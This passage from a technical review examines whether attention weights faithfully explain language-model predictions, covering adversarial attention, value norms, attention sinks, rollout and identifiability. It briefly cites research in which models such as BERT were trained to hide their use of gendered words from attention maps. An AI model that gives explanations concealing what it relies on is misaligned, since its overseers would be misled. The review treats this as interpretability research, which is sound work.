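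Serrano and Smith concluded that attention "noisily predicts" importance, a milder claim than the title "Attention is not Explanation". They also warned that multi-head attention and self-attention, which transformers use, might behave differently.

### The reply: weights belong to a trained model

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found Jain and Wallace's correlation results convincing but rejected their argument from alternative weights. A component trained together with the rest of the model computes the attention weights. Jain and Wallace detached the weights from that component and searched for adversarial alternatives separately for each text, without showing that any single model would produce all of them. They had acknowledged that the attention layer might be unlikely to produce these weights.

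Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected that attention offers *an* explanation, which need not be the only one. An average review in the IMDb film data has 179 words, and the model combines their hidden states into a single number. Many different sets of weights can give the same number, so we should expect a search to find some.

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed better tests. On a poster about the work, they wrote that if attention is a faithful explanation, it should be necessary for good performance, and the weights should be useful even to a model without context. They also wrote that if trained models can differ widely in their attention while making similar predictions, the weights might be bad explanations.

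Wiegreffe and Pinter trained models whose attention weights were always uniform to find out whether attention was necessary. This made little difference on several tasks. On the two news datasets, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934. They dropped these datasets, remarking that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". We can learn little from unchanged predictions after shuffling on such a task, since a model can do it well without learning any attention weights.

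Next, they trained eight models that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting values. For short film-review sentences (SST), the weights were similar across models. For discharge summaries without a diabetes diagnosis, the weights varied a lot even without adversarial training, which makes the very different adversarial weights on those texts less impressive. This variation is also a problem for anyone who wants to interpret the weights, because ordinary training can produce models that distribute their attention quite differently on the same text.

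Wiegreffe and Pinter's diagnostic test used a much simpler model that processes each word without seeing its neighbours. They trained it with fixed attention weights taken from other sources, including the BiLSTM. If the BiLSTM's weights pick out useful words, they should help this model too. The table gives F1 scores for the four datasets Wiegreffe and Pinter kept.

| Model and source of its weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
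|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| BiLSTM, uniform weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simple model, uniform weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple model, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple model, weights from the BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Simple model, weights from an adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

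The simple model performed better with the BiLSTM's attention weights than with weights it learned itself. With the BiLSTM's weights, it even outperformed a BiLSTM with uniform weights. So the BiLSTM's learned weights contain information about which words matter for the task.

The adversary in the last row is a complete model that Wiegreffe and Pinter trained to imitate the original's predictions with different attention. For each text, the training minimized

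$$\mathcal{L} = \text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b),$$

where $a$ is the adversary and $b$ the original model. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is another measure of the distance between two sets of weights, and a larger $\lambda$ pushes them further apart. This corrects the flaw they saw in the earlier search, because one set of learned parameters now has to produce the weights for every text.

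On all four datasets, Wiegreffe and Pinter found an adversarial model whose attention weights had an average Jensen-Shannon divergence above 0.4 from the original model's, with about the same F1 score. They concluded that attention weights are fairly easy to manipulate, but that Jain and Wallace had considerably exaggerated how easy it is. In one review that praises "brilliant and moving performances", Jain and Wallace's method moved all the weight to a single arbitrary word, while the trained adversary still spread its weight over several.

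Wiegreffe and Pinter took the poor scores in the last row as evidence that the original weights had captured something the adversarial ones had lost. (Anemia is an exception, perhaps because a few telltale words make the useful weights hard to replace.) But the result also supports the sceptics, because it shows that a model can predict just as well when its weights are a bad guide to the useful words. The IMDb adversary in that row had its own F1 score of 0.905 as a classifier, slightly above the original's 0.902. The diagnostic shows that ordinary training tends to produce informative weights, but not that a given prediction depended on them.

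In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) trained models, including BERT, to put almost no attention on words such as "he" and "she" while still using those words to predict whether someone was a physician or a surgeon.

### Why the choice of task matters

Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, argued that classifying a single text is a poor test of attention. In these classifiers the weight comes from

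$$u_i = \tanh(W h_i + b), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{u_i \cdot c}}{\sum_j e^{u_j \cdot c}},$$

where $W$, $b$ and $c$ are the same for every text once training ends. A word's raw score depends on nothing but its own hidden state. Vashishth and colleagues therefore compare this kind of attention to a gate, which turns the signal from each word up or down. When a task involves two texts, the score also depends on the second text, such as a question about the passage. In translation it depends on what the model has written so far.

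They replaced the learned attention weights with uniform ones, either from the start of training or only when testing the finished model. They also shuffled the attention weights in finished models. The table shows results for three of their tasks, with accuracy in percent for the first two and BLEU for translation.

| Task | Learned weights | Uniform from the start | Uniform only in testing | Shuffled in testing |
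|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 90.7 | 89.9 | 84.4 | 85.6 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (SNLI) | 75.7 | 33.9 | 32.8 | 34.7 |
| English-German translation (Multi30k) | 31.3 | 20.9 | 1.9 | 1.6 |

Attention is essential for the last two tasks, so Jain and Wallace's conclusion does not hold for attention in general. But the contrast on SNLI is partly a result of the design, because in these models the second sentence can affect the answer only through the attention weights. With uniform weights, the classifier receives no information about the second sentence, and accuracy falls to about chance for three possible answers. The experiment shows that the weights carry necessary information, but not that the word with the largest weight is the reason for a particular answer.

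### What the two sides disagree about

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as an explanation. Jain and Wallace asked whether attention shows why a model made its prediction, and they took it as a sign of failure if other weights would have given the same prediction. But if a review contains three damning sentences, the model may use all three and still reach the same answer if any one is removed. An attention map that highlights only one of them would be incomplete but not false. Jain and Wallace recognized this problem and maintained that a model should highlight all plausible explanations, but accepted that others may be satisfied with a sufficient one.

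A further difficulty is that a trained adversary is a different model from the original and may reach the same answers in a different way. Each model's attention weights could then describe its own computation well. Showing that a model's weights are unfaithful requires evidence about that model. Serrano and Smith provide some, because they deleted weights inside the model under study, although this method too can miss evidence that the text repeats.

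Wiegreffe and Pinter pointed out that some researchers want only a plausible account of a decision. The existence of other accounts is then no objection, but researchers have to ask people whether the account is plausible, which Jain and Wallace had not done. Vashishth and colleagues asked annotators whether the three words with the largest weights were relevant to the prediction. For film reviews, the annotators judged them relevant in 84% of cases. Shuffling the weights reduced this to 12%, yet the model still classified 84% of the reviews correctly, compared with 91% before. On a question-answering task from the bAbI collection, shuffling reduced correct answers from 98% to 24%. The film-review weights were thus highly plausible, although most of the predictions did not depend on them.

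The two sides were closer on faithfulness than their papers' titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter wrote that their adversarial models should give pause to anyone who wants one true, faithful account from attention. They cautioned against a "one-size-fits-all stance" in AIhub's *Explaining machine learning models for natural language* (2020) and encouraged researchers to test each model and task separately.

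### From recurrent models to transformers

Most of these experiments used recurrent models with one or two attention layers, and their results may not carry over to transformers. In a transformer, attention is the only way for information to move between positions, and each layer works on the previous layer's output. The comparison with a gate also fails because each position has its own query. When Vashishth and colleagues shuffled the weights in BERT's layers, performance dropped substantially even on single-text classification. Hassid and colleagues' later finding that BERT can often perform adequately with averaged attention maps is compatible with this result, because averaging preserves regular patterns, such as attention to the previous word, that shuffling destroys.

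The type of attention may also matter. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang, 2022) measured how much information each hidden state contains about the model's output. In BiLSTMs, weights from the formula above tracked the informative hidden states better than weights from scaled dot products, the kind transformers use. But Jain and Wallace had found the two kinds generally comparable in their tests.

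More recently, *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) compared several ways of scoring the importance of input words in two GPT-style models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The methods included the raw attention of the last layer and a set of random scores. Huang and Chan erased word vectors at random, with probabilities based on the scores, and kept the same expected number of words for every method.

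When Huang and Chan kept high-scoring words more often than low-scoring ones, attention scores preserved the output better than random scores did (0.493 against 0.427 for one model and 0.461 against 0.365 for the other), and gradient methods did about as well as attention. When they removed high-scoring words more often, attention scores disturbed the output about as much as random scores did (0.768 against 0.779 and 0.507 against 0.499), and gradient methods clearly beat random scores for only one of the models. Last-layer attention therefore contains some information about which words matter, but these tests give little reason to prefer it to gradients.

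### Raising attention in GPT-style models

Huang and Chan changed the input, whereas Dangal and Shakya changed the attention weights themselves in four GPT-style models (*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, July 2026). They tested the idea that function tokens (articles, prepositions and punctuation marks) help a model carry context forward. If these tokens help through the attention they receive, increasing that attention should improve the model's use of context.

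In every head and layer, they added a constant $\delta$ to the raw score of each function token before the softmax:

$$\alpha'_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij} + B_j}}{\sum_l e^{s_{il} + B_l}}, \qquad B_j = \begin{cases} \delta & \text{if token } j \text{ is a function token,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Unlike Jain and Wallace, they left the attention mechanism connected to the rest of the model, so each layer computed its weights from the altered output of the layer below. They also checked that the attention weights had changed. At the largest setting, $\delta = 2$, average attention to function tokens rose by 16% in OPT-1.3B and by 24% in Llama-3.2-1B.

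GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B showed no significant improvement at any distance. Llama-3.2-3B got worse by up to 5 percentage points. OPT-1.3B improved by up to 2.8 points at short distances and worsened by up to 1.5 points at longer ones, for a net effect of about zero. Yet in another experiment, inserting commas at likely clause boundaries harmed GPT-2's predictions much less than inserting random words at random positions. This comparison is imperfect because the commas also went in better places in the sentence. Dangal and Shakya conclude that function tokens contribute through the contents of their hidden states, and that how much attention they receive matters little.

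Their second argument is weaker. They report that faster decay of attention with distance did not predict worse recall in a test where the model had to pick the right invented name from four. Their main example is that OPT-1.3B succeeded in 84% of trials at a distance of 80 tokens, compared with 58.5% for Llama-3.2-1B. But attention decays faster in the Llama model, so this is the result we would expect if faster decay did make recall worse.

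The intervention has limits too. The largest model had 3.2 billion parameters, and all four were base models, not further trained as chat assistants. Dangal and Shakya ran both Llama models with only two random seeds, and they call the harm to the larger one preliminary. They verified the increase in attention only for tokens five positions back. At distances of 40 to 90 tokens, where several of the null results matter most, the softmax or an attention sink could have absorbed the change. They also applied the same constant to every head, so more attention from a few particular heads might still have helped.

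## What does an attention weight leave out of the computation?

An attention weight sets how much of a value vector a head passes on, but the effect also depends on the length and direction of that vector. Many heads also put most of their weight on the first token, which adds little to their output. In the higher layers, the vectors a head draws on no longer stand for single words. Researchers have proposed corrected scores for each problem, and these usually agree better with experiments than raw attention weights do.

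### The length of the value vector

The earlier softmax example gave three tokens weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Suppose their value vectors are the single numbers 0.1, 2 and 1. Multiplying each value by its unrounded weight gives 0.067, 0.489 and 0.090, which add up to an output of 0.646. The first token gets two thirds of the attention but supplies only about 10% of the output, while the second supplies about 76%.

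Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, applied the same reasoning to real heads. After a head has added up its value vectors, the layer multiplies the result by that head's part of the output matrix, $W_O$. Multiplying each value vector first and adding afterwards gives the same result, so the head's contribution to the layer is

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,\tilde{v}_j, \qquad \tilde{v}_j = v_j W_O .$$

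Here $\tilde{v}_j$ is the projected value vector of token $j$. The norm-based analysis replaces the weight $\alpha_{ij}$ with the norm (length) of the whole term, $\alpha_{ij}\,\|\tilde{v}_j\|$.

Kobayashi and colleagues tested this on BERT-base with the Wikipedia passages that Clark and colleagues had used. Within a head, the length of the projected vectors typically varied between 0.78 and 1.22 times the average. In the most variable head, it ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. The separator token SEP contributed little despite its large attention weights. The rank correlation between attention weight and vector length was −0.69 for SEP, so the two largely cancelled out, compared with only −0.06 for ordinary words. This supports the idea that attention to SEP amounts to doing nothing.

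BERT also gives common words shorter vectors. The rank correlation between the length of a word's vector and the word's frequency rank, where rank 1 is the most common word, was 0.75, while the correlation between frequency rank and attention weight was only 0.06. BERT therefore seems to play down common, uninformative words through their value vectors, which a reader who looks only at the weights would miss.

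In a second experiment, Kobayashi and colleagues used a German-English translation model to match words between the two languages. For each English word, they picked the German word with the largest weight or norm, then compared these matches with human annotations. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8 with weights and 25.0 with norms. GIZA++, a program built for this purpose, had an error rate of 21.0. Averaged over all layers, the rates were 68.5 with weights and 60.4 with norms, so most layers aligned words poorly by either measure. Agreement with annotators makes the norms more plausible, but it doesn't show that the translations depended on these links.

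### The direction of the value vector

Lengths are not enough either, because vectors pointing in different directions can cancel out. Suppose the third token's value in the example is −2 instead of 1. The products are then 0.067, 0.489 and −0.180, and the output is 0.376. The first token contributes 18% of this, the second 130%, and the third −48% because its product is negative.

Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, extended this calculation to vectors. They measure how far each token's term reaches in the direction of the output $y_i$, as a fraction of the output's length. The dot product of two vectors equals the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, so the score splits into three factors:

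$$c_{ij} = \frac{y_i \cdot \alpha_{ij}\tilde{v}_j}{\|y_i\|^2} = \alpha_{ij} \times \frac{\|\tilde{v}_j\|}{\|y_i\|} \times \cos(y_i, \tilde{v}_j).$$

The factors are the attention weight, the relative norm and the cosine. The cosine is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. Because the terms add up to $y_i$, the contribution weights of a position sum to one, as attention weights do, but some can be negative. In their experiments, Cunningham and Cirone mostly used the combined output of all heads in a layer as $y_i$, so that a token in an unimportant head gets a low score.

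In Llama-3.1-8B, attention weights alone explained 45% of the variance in the contribution weights of all tokens after the first. Adding the norm raised this to 58%, while adding the cosine instead raised it to 83%, so for these tokens, leaving out direction matters more than leaving out length. For the first token, attention weights alone explained only 8% of the variance.

Cunningham and Cirone then tested whether the scores identify tokens that the model needs. They used four models with seven or eight billion parameters: Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B. In each layer, they set the projected value vectors of the highest-scoring or lowest-scoring tokens to zero and measured the change in perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. If a score identifies the tokens the model needs, zeroing the vectors of the highest-scoring tokens should raise perplexity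 a lot, and zeroing those of the lowest-scoring tokens should raise it very little.

On a set of school mathematics problems, contribution weights beat raw attention and two norm-based scores for every model and removal rate. Raw attention did worst. The ranking was mostly the same on educational web pages, although DeepSeek-7B deviated from it at first when its top tokens were removed. The results appear only as curves, so it is hard to tell how large the advantage is.

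The main comparison also left out some important tokens. Cunningham and Cirone did not allow the removal of attention sinks, which they identified by a cosine above 0.95 with the beginning-of-text marker, arguing that removing meaningless tokens would confuse a test of which words matter. When they did allow it, removing the tokens with the most attention made the models collapse immediately. They count this against attention, because it ranks meaningless tokens highest. But a score is supposed to do well on this test if removing its top tokens does great harm, as removing attention's top tokens did. The experiments therefore support contribution weights as a measure of which words' content matters, but provide less evidence about what else a model needs to keep working.

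### Attention sinks

*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "attention sink" for tokens that attract a lot of attention regardless of their meaning. To run chat models on endless text with limited memory, the researchers kept only the keys and values of the most recent tokens. When Llama-2-13B processed a long book with only the last 1,024 tokens in memory, its perplexity was 5,158. Perplexity was 5.40 when they kept the first four tokens and the last 1,020, and 5.60 when they replaced those first four with line breaks. The model performed well in this test only when some tokens were kept in the first positions, but the content of those tokens made little difference.

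Sinks take up much of the attention in large models. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), Qiu and colleagues measured a 15-billion-parameter model that put 46.7% of its attention on the first token, a share that reached 83% in one layer. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) also lists sinks in BERT, RoBERTa and models that process images.

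A sink also makes the other weights hard to read. If the first token gets a weight of 0.90 and a later word gets 0.05, that word has half the remaining weight but looks negligible in the attention map. The sink looks far more important than it is. In Cunningham and Cirone's study of Llama models, the first token received 63% of the attention in the one-billion-parameter model but accounted for 24% of the output. They report 71% and 14% for the eight-billion-parameter model, but the row for the three-billion-parameter model is identical, so one of the two may be a copying error.

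Softmax encourages sinks because a head's attention weights must sum to one. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the first tokens receive the surplus weight because every later position can see them, so training can easily make them a default. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token's key and value vectors are both unusually short. A short key would normally produce a small raw score, but this one points in nearly the same direction as the queries, so the score is large anyway. Because the value vector is short, the token adds little to the output despite its large weight.

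Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that puts its weight on the previous token when that token is an apostrophe. Otherwise, the head puts its weight on the marker at the beginning of the text, which has the shortest value vector in their example.

Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved that a similar task requires a sink. At a trigger token, the model must output the average of the content tokens so far, including the trigger, and at every other position it must output zero. If a head without a sink spreads its weight over content tokens at a position where the output should be zero, their value vectors must be close to zero, and the head can no longer output their average at the trigger. At such positions, the head must therefore put nearly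 all its weight on the first token, which has no content in this task.

With one attention layer, a sink must form at every position except the trigger. With several layers, the proof guarantees only that a sink forms at some position in at least one layer. Ran-Milo also constructed a solution without a sink by replacing the softmax with a function that sets negative scores to zero and doesn't force the weights to sum to one. The proof shows that softmax can make a sink unavoidable, but because the task is artificial, it does not establish that real models need all their sinks.

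### What sinks do for the model

Xiao and colleagues described sinks as positions that take up surplus attention. Barbero and colleagues think sinks also limit how much information each attention layer mixes across positions. Too much mixing over many layers would make all the hidden states alike, and a head that puts its weight on the first token mixes very little.

To test this, Barbero and colleagues changed one word in Gemma 7B's input, such as "greatest" to "best", and measured how far the change spread through the hidden states. It spread much further when they removed the beginning-of-text marker. However, removing the marker may also damage the model in other ways. In a small model they had trained with the marker always in first place, removing it raised the prediction error from 2.69 to 7.56. The wider spread in Gemma may therefore be partly due to such damage.

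Their account also predicts more sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. In the Llama 3.1 family, 46% of heads in the 8-billion-parameter model put an average weight of at least 0.8 on the first token, compared with 73% in the 70-billion-parameter model and 78% in the 405-billion-parameter model. Among models of about 120 million parameters, those trained on longer texts had more sinks, and those trained on only 128 tokens at a time had almost none.

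A later study found less support for the second prediction. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) trained models with seven billion parameters and measured the share of heads with a sink. Raising the maximum length of training texts from 256 to 4,096 tokens only increased the share from 42.1% to 46.0%. But when the training ignored prediction errors in the first 1,024 positions of each text, the share fell to 13.0% without worsening perplexity. Sun and colleagues concluded that sinks mainly help heads concentrate on nearby words when distant ones are not useful. The models in the two studies differ greatly in size, which may explain part of the disagreement.

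Sun and colleagues also gave each head a gate, a learned factor that can reduce the head's output depending on the current hidden state. The share of heads with a sink fell from 46.0% to as little as 4.5%, while perplexity barely changed (10.1 without gates, 10.0 with them). Gates that did not respond to the input left most of the sinks in place. Ordinary models therefore seem to use sinks as a substitute for an input-dependent gate, and they don't need sinks when they have such a gate.

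Cunningham and Cirone argue that attention sinks actively suppress information. In Llama-3.1-8B, the value vector of the first token, the sink, points slightly away from those of other tokens, with an average cosine of about −0.2. The other tokens' vectors have an average cosine of about 0.2 with each other, so many small weights on irrelevant words can add up to a push in a shared direction. The sink's vector counteracts this push. Suppose the sink's value is −0.1 and the other tokens' values average 1. A weight of about 0.91 on the sink brings the output to zero, whereas a weight of 1 would give −0.1. In real heads, too, the output was smallest at a sink weight below 1.

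When Cunningham and Cirone shrank the sink's value vector towards zero in layers 2 to 30, perplexity rose steadily. This is good evidence that the vector does something, since shrinking it should hardly matter if the sink were only a passive store. It does not prove that the vector's purpose is suppression, because perplexity could also rise if later layers had come to rely on the vector as a constant. The literature review in *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on models that process both images and text, mentions another possibility, that the sink may encode information about the whole input.

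These accounts are partly compatible. A head that puts its surplus weight on a short vector also mixes less information across tokens, and a vector that points the other way can reduce the output further. It is still unclear how much the sink's own content matters. Under all of these accounts, a large weight on the first token does not mean that the first word was especially relevant.

### Why deep hidden states no longer stand for single words

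Contribution weights correct how we read a single layer, but most questions about a model's answer concern the input words. An attention map labels each position with its input word, even though by the middle layers the hidden state there also contains information from many other words. The residual connection limits this mixing, but the feed-forward block then transforms the result in ways the map doesn't show.

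*On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) used gradients to estimate how much each input word contributes to each of BERT's hidden states. Another word contributed more than the position's own word in 18% of cases in layer 6 and 30% in the last two layers. Even then, the original word could often be recovered from the hidden state. An attention map labels each position with its original word, so in higher layers the labels describe the hidden states less completely, but they are not arbitrary.

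Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) take a stronger view in *LLMs Explain't*. They tried to use attention maps to study relations such as the one between "Labradoodle" and "dog", and concluded that the method fails because token identity is lost by the middle layers. As evidence, they report that the similarity between a token's hidden state and its original vector "dropped substantially". They also found that the maps still looked linguistically structured after they shuffled the token vectors, added noise to the raw attention scores and swapped positions.

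The paper gives no numbers for either finding and no criterion for whether a map looked structured. A drop in similarity is also weak evidence that a word's identity is lost, because a hidden state can change direction and still let a classifier recover the word. The result about altered inputs would be more troubling if a measured experiment confirmed it, because a sensible-looking map would then be no sign that the model had processed the sentence sensibly.

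In *Telling BERT's Full Story*, Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer (2020) compared the attention weights of each head in BERT-base with a gradient-based estimate of what the head's output depends on. They limited their 1,800 inputs to 64 tokens, because with longer inputs different weights can produce the same output. When they traced the output only to the hidden states that entered the head, the estimate's correlation with attention was above 0.85 for 90% of the heads. The correlation fell below 0.5 for most heads after four layers when they traced the output back to the input words, and the median was below 0.25 in the last four layers.

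Averaged over many texts, heads in BERT's early layers attend mostly to earlier positions, and heads in its later layers attend mostly to later ones. The hidden states in the later layers already contain information about the words to the left, so those heads use the input much more evenly than their attention weights indicate. Someone who looked only at a late layer's weights might wrongly conclude that it draws mainly on the words to the right.

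Pascual and colleagues also disagree with the "do nothing" reading of SEP. They found that SEP's hidden states store general context, which heads in the middle layers then retrieve. Kobayashi and colleagues had found that SEP contributes very little, but the two results do not necessarily conflict, because Pascual and colleagues scaled their estimates to sum to one for each output. Their scores show where an output comes from, but not whether the output is large enough to matter.

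### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed a simple way to trace attention back to the input words. Attention rollout first averages the maps of all heads in a layer into one map $A$. It then adds the residual connection by assuming that half of each new hidden state comes from attention and half from the position's own previous state. Finally, it multiplies the maps of all layers up to layer $L$:

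$$\hat{A}_l = 0.5\,A_l + 0.5\,I, \qquad R = \hat{A}_L\,\hat{A}_{L-1}\cdots\hat{A}_1 .$$

$I$ is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. As *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) explains, this multiplication is equivalent to multiplying the weights along every path from an input word to a hidden state and adding up the results.

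Take a model with two tokens and two layers. In layer 2, the first position puts a weight of 0.9 on itself and 0.1 on the second position. In layer 1, the first position had put 0.2 on itself and 0.8 on the second, and the second had put 0.5 on each. With the residual connection, the layer 2 weights become 0.95 and 0.05. The layer 1 weights become 0.6 and 0.4 for the first position, and 0.25 and 0.75 for the second. The second word's share in the final state of the first position is then

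$$0.95 \times 0.4 + 0.05 \times 0.75 \approx 0.42 .$$

From the map of layer 2 alone, the second word appears to have supplied 10%, but its share under rollout is 42%, because most of that share had already arrived in layer 1.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer model that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural after phrases such as "the key to the cabinets". They replaced each word in turn with a placeholder and measured how much the probability of the right answer changed. In the last layer, these changes had a rank correlation of 0.71 with rollout and 0.29 with raw attention. In the first layer, raw attention did better, with 0.69 against 0.32. Rollout therefore helps where information has already mixed, as it was designed to.

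The improvement did not carry over to every model. In a DistilBERT model (a smaller version of BERT) trained to classify film reviews, both methods correlated weakly with gradients, at 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout in the last layer. Abnar and Zuidema also warned that rollout favours early tokens in GPT-style models, because these models block attention to later tokens. Attention sinks probably make this worse, because rollout counts the weight on a sink as information that moved.

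Rollout also ignores the value vectors and the feed-forward blocks. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) calls rollout's equal split between attention and the residual connection unjustified, and proposes a direct test called Value Zeroing. The test sets one token's value vectors to zero in a layer but leaves the queries and keys alone, so the attention weights stay the same. The score is the change in another token's hidden state at the end of the layer, so it covers the residual connection, the normalisation and the feed-forward block as well as attention.

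The paper compared the methods on sentences where a single word determines the right answer, such as "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", where "pictures" requires "do" rather than "does". BERT chose the right form in 96% of cases, so it must have used that word. Yet raw attention from the blanked-out position identified it less well than random scores did. Including the length of the value vectors helped considerably. Adding the residual connection and the first normalisation step made it look as if BERT hardly used the word. The word's influence showed up clearly across the layers only when Value Zeroing also included the feed-forward block.

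## Can different attention patterns produce the same behaviour?

On a long enough text, many different sets of attention weights give exactly the same output from a head. Models trained on the same task can also reach almost the same accuracy with attention maps that look nothing alike. Both claims have mathematical arguments behind them, but critics have found a real gap in the argument about single heads, and the argument about whole models comes from a small artificial language of brackets.

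### Many sets of weights, one output

Suppose an attention head draws on three tokens whose value vectors are the single numbers 1, 2 and 3. Attention weights of (0, 1, 0) give an output of 2, and so do weights of (0.5, 0, 0.5). Only the output goes on to the rest of the model, so both sets of weights lead to the same prediction.

*On Identifiability in Transformers* calls attention weights identifiable if one can work them out uniquely from the head's output. To see when this fails, stack the projected value vectors of all $n$ tokens as the rows of a matrix $T$, and write the weights for one position as a row $a$. The output is then $aT$. A head's value vectors have only $d_v$ numbers each, so at most $d_v$ rows of $T$ can be independent of each other, however long the text is. If $n$ is larger than $d_v$, some rows are combinations of others, and there are nonzero vectors $x$ for which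 $xT = 0$. These vectors form the null space of $T$, which has at least $n - d_v$ dimensions. Adding any of them to the weights leaves the output unchanged:

$$(a + x)\,T = aT + xT = aT .$$

The new weights must still look like the result of a softmax, so they have to sum to one and none can be negative. The entries of $x$ must therefore add up to zero, which costs one dimension and leaves at least $n - d_v - 1$. Negative weights are easy to avoid because softmax weights are always above zero, so a small enough step keeps them there. In the example, $x$ can be any multiple of (1, −2, 1), and adding half of that vector turns (0, 1, 0) into (0.5, 0, 0.5). (A softmax never gives a weight of exactly 0, but 0.05, 0.9, 0.05 and 0.45, 0.1, 0.45 would make the same point.)

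In BERT-base, $d_v$ is 64, so with an input of 128 tokens, one can change a position's weights in at least 63 independent directions without changing the head's output. These changes have no effect on the prediction, whereas the adversarial weights that Jain and Wallace searched for left it almost unchanged.

A researcher can read off a head's actual weights, so the uncertainty is about how much those weights explain. If two sets of weights give the same output, the difference between them cannot help explain the prediction.

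### Effective attention

*On Identifiability in Transformers* also proposes a remedy, which is to subtract the part of the weights that lies in the null space. What remains is the effective attention:

$$a^{\perp} = a - P(a),$$

where $P(a)$ is the projection of $a$ onto the null space of $T$. In the example, both (0, 1, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.5) have the effective attention (1/7, 2/7, 3/7), which still gives an output of 2. These numbers add up to 6/7, so they are no longer shares of a whole, and in other cases some are negative.

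Effective attention is unique, but it doesn't reliably show which tokens a head attended to. In this example, the third token gets the largest effective weight, even though one of the two original sets of weights gave it zero. Effective attention is the shortest vector of weights that produces the head's output, so it depends only on that output and the value vectors. It also tends to be small for tokens with short value vectors. When the paper applied it to BERT, the large average weight on the separator token SEP in the middle layers disappeared, which fits Kobayashi and colleagues' earlier finding that SEP's value vectors are short. For texts of fewer than 64 tokens, effective and ordinary attention were identical, and the correlation between them fell as texts got longer.

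Sun and Marasović (2021) tested the idea more widely in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*. They fine-tuned BERT-base on five GLUE tasks and sorted its attention maps with Kovaleva and colleagues' image classifier. On the paraphrase task MRPC, the share of maps with vertical stripes, with or without diagonals, fell from 46.7% for ordinary attention to 16.6% for effective attention. The share of block patterns, where tokens draw on their own sentence, rose from 3.4% to 25.5%. On most tasks, effective attention in the last layer gave much less weight to SEP and punctuation and more to nouns, verbs and pronouns. The classification token CLS kept its weight, although *On Identifiability in Transformers* had suggested otherwise and Kobayashi and colleagues had measured only a small contribution from it.

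Sun and Marasović conclude that effective attention has more potential to show the linguistic features a model uses for its task. The evidence for this is modest. Kovaleva and colleagues considered heterogeneous maps the most likely to reflect linguistic structure, but with effective attention the share of these maps hardly changed on MRPC and fell from 50.4% to 39.4% on a sentence-similarity task. The classifier that sorted the maps had learned from ordinary attention maps, so it may be less reliable on effective ones.

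The size of the change on MRPC is also puzzling. According to *On Identifiability in Transformers*, inputs in that task's development set average 58 tokens, and the two kinds of attention should be the same for texts that short. Padding might explain the change. If Sun and Marasović padded short inputs to 128 positions, $T$ would have enough rows for a null space, but the effective attention would then partly reflect the padding.

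### Which steps of the argument hold?

The rank argument shows which weights would produce the same output for given value vectors, but not whether any queries and keys could produce those weights. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues, 2021) points out that this omission matters because all positions share the same keys. If each key has $d_k$ numbers, the full table of raw scores can have at most $d_k$ linearly independent rows. A head can therefore produce any weights for one position, given the right keys, but it cannot produce every combination of weights across all positions.

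Bhardwaj and colleagues tested this on a film-review classifier with $d_k = 64$. For each review of 66 to 128 tokens, they constructed 1,000 alternative attention maps that gave the same output as the original. Every alternative needed a table of raw scores with more than 64 independent rows, so the head could not have produced any of them. This is a gap in the original proof. But they drew the alternatives at random, so others might satisfy the limit, and they conclude that attention weights can still be non-unique.

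They also showed that a different design can avoid much of the problem. In a one-layer model, they made each value vector 512 numbers long and added the heads' outputs instead of joining them end to end. In practice, this made the weights identifiable for reviews of up to about 380 tokens. The change did not reduce accuracy, which was 0.877 on film reviews with $d_k = 64$, compared with 0.803 for the ordinary design.

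Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, call the formal arguments against attention incorrect. They object that the rank argument does not show that several of the alternatives satisfy the softmax constraints. This objection fails because *On Identifiability in Transformers* adds those constraints in a separate step and shows that alternatives still exist.

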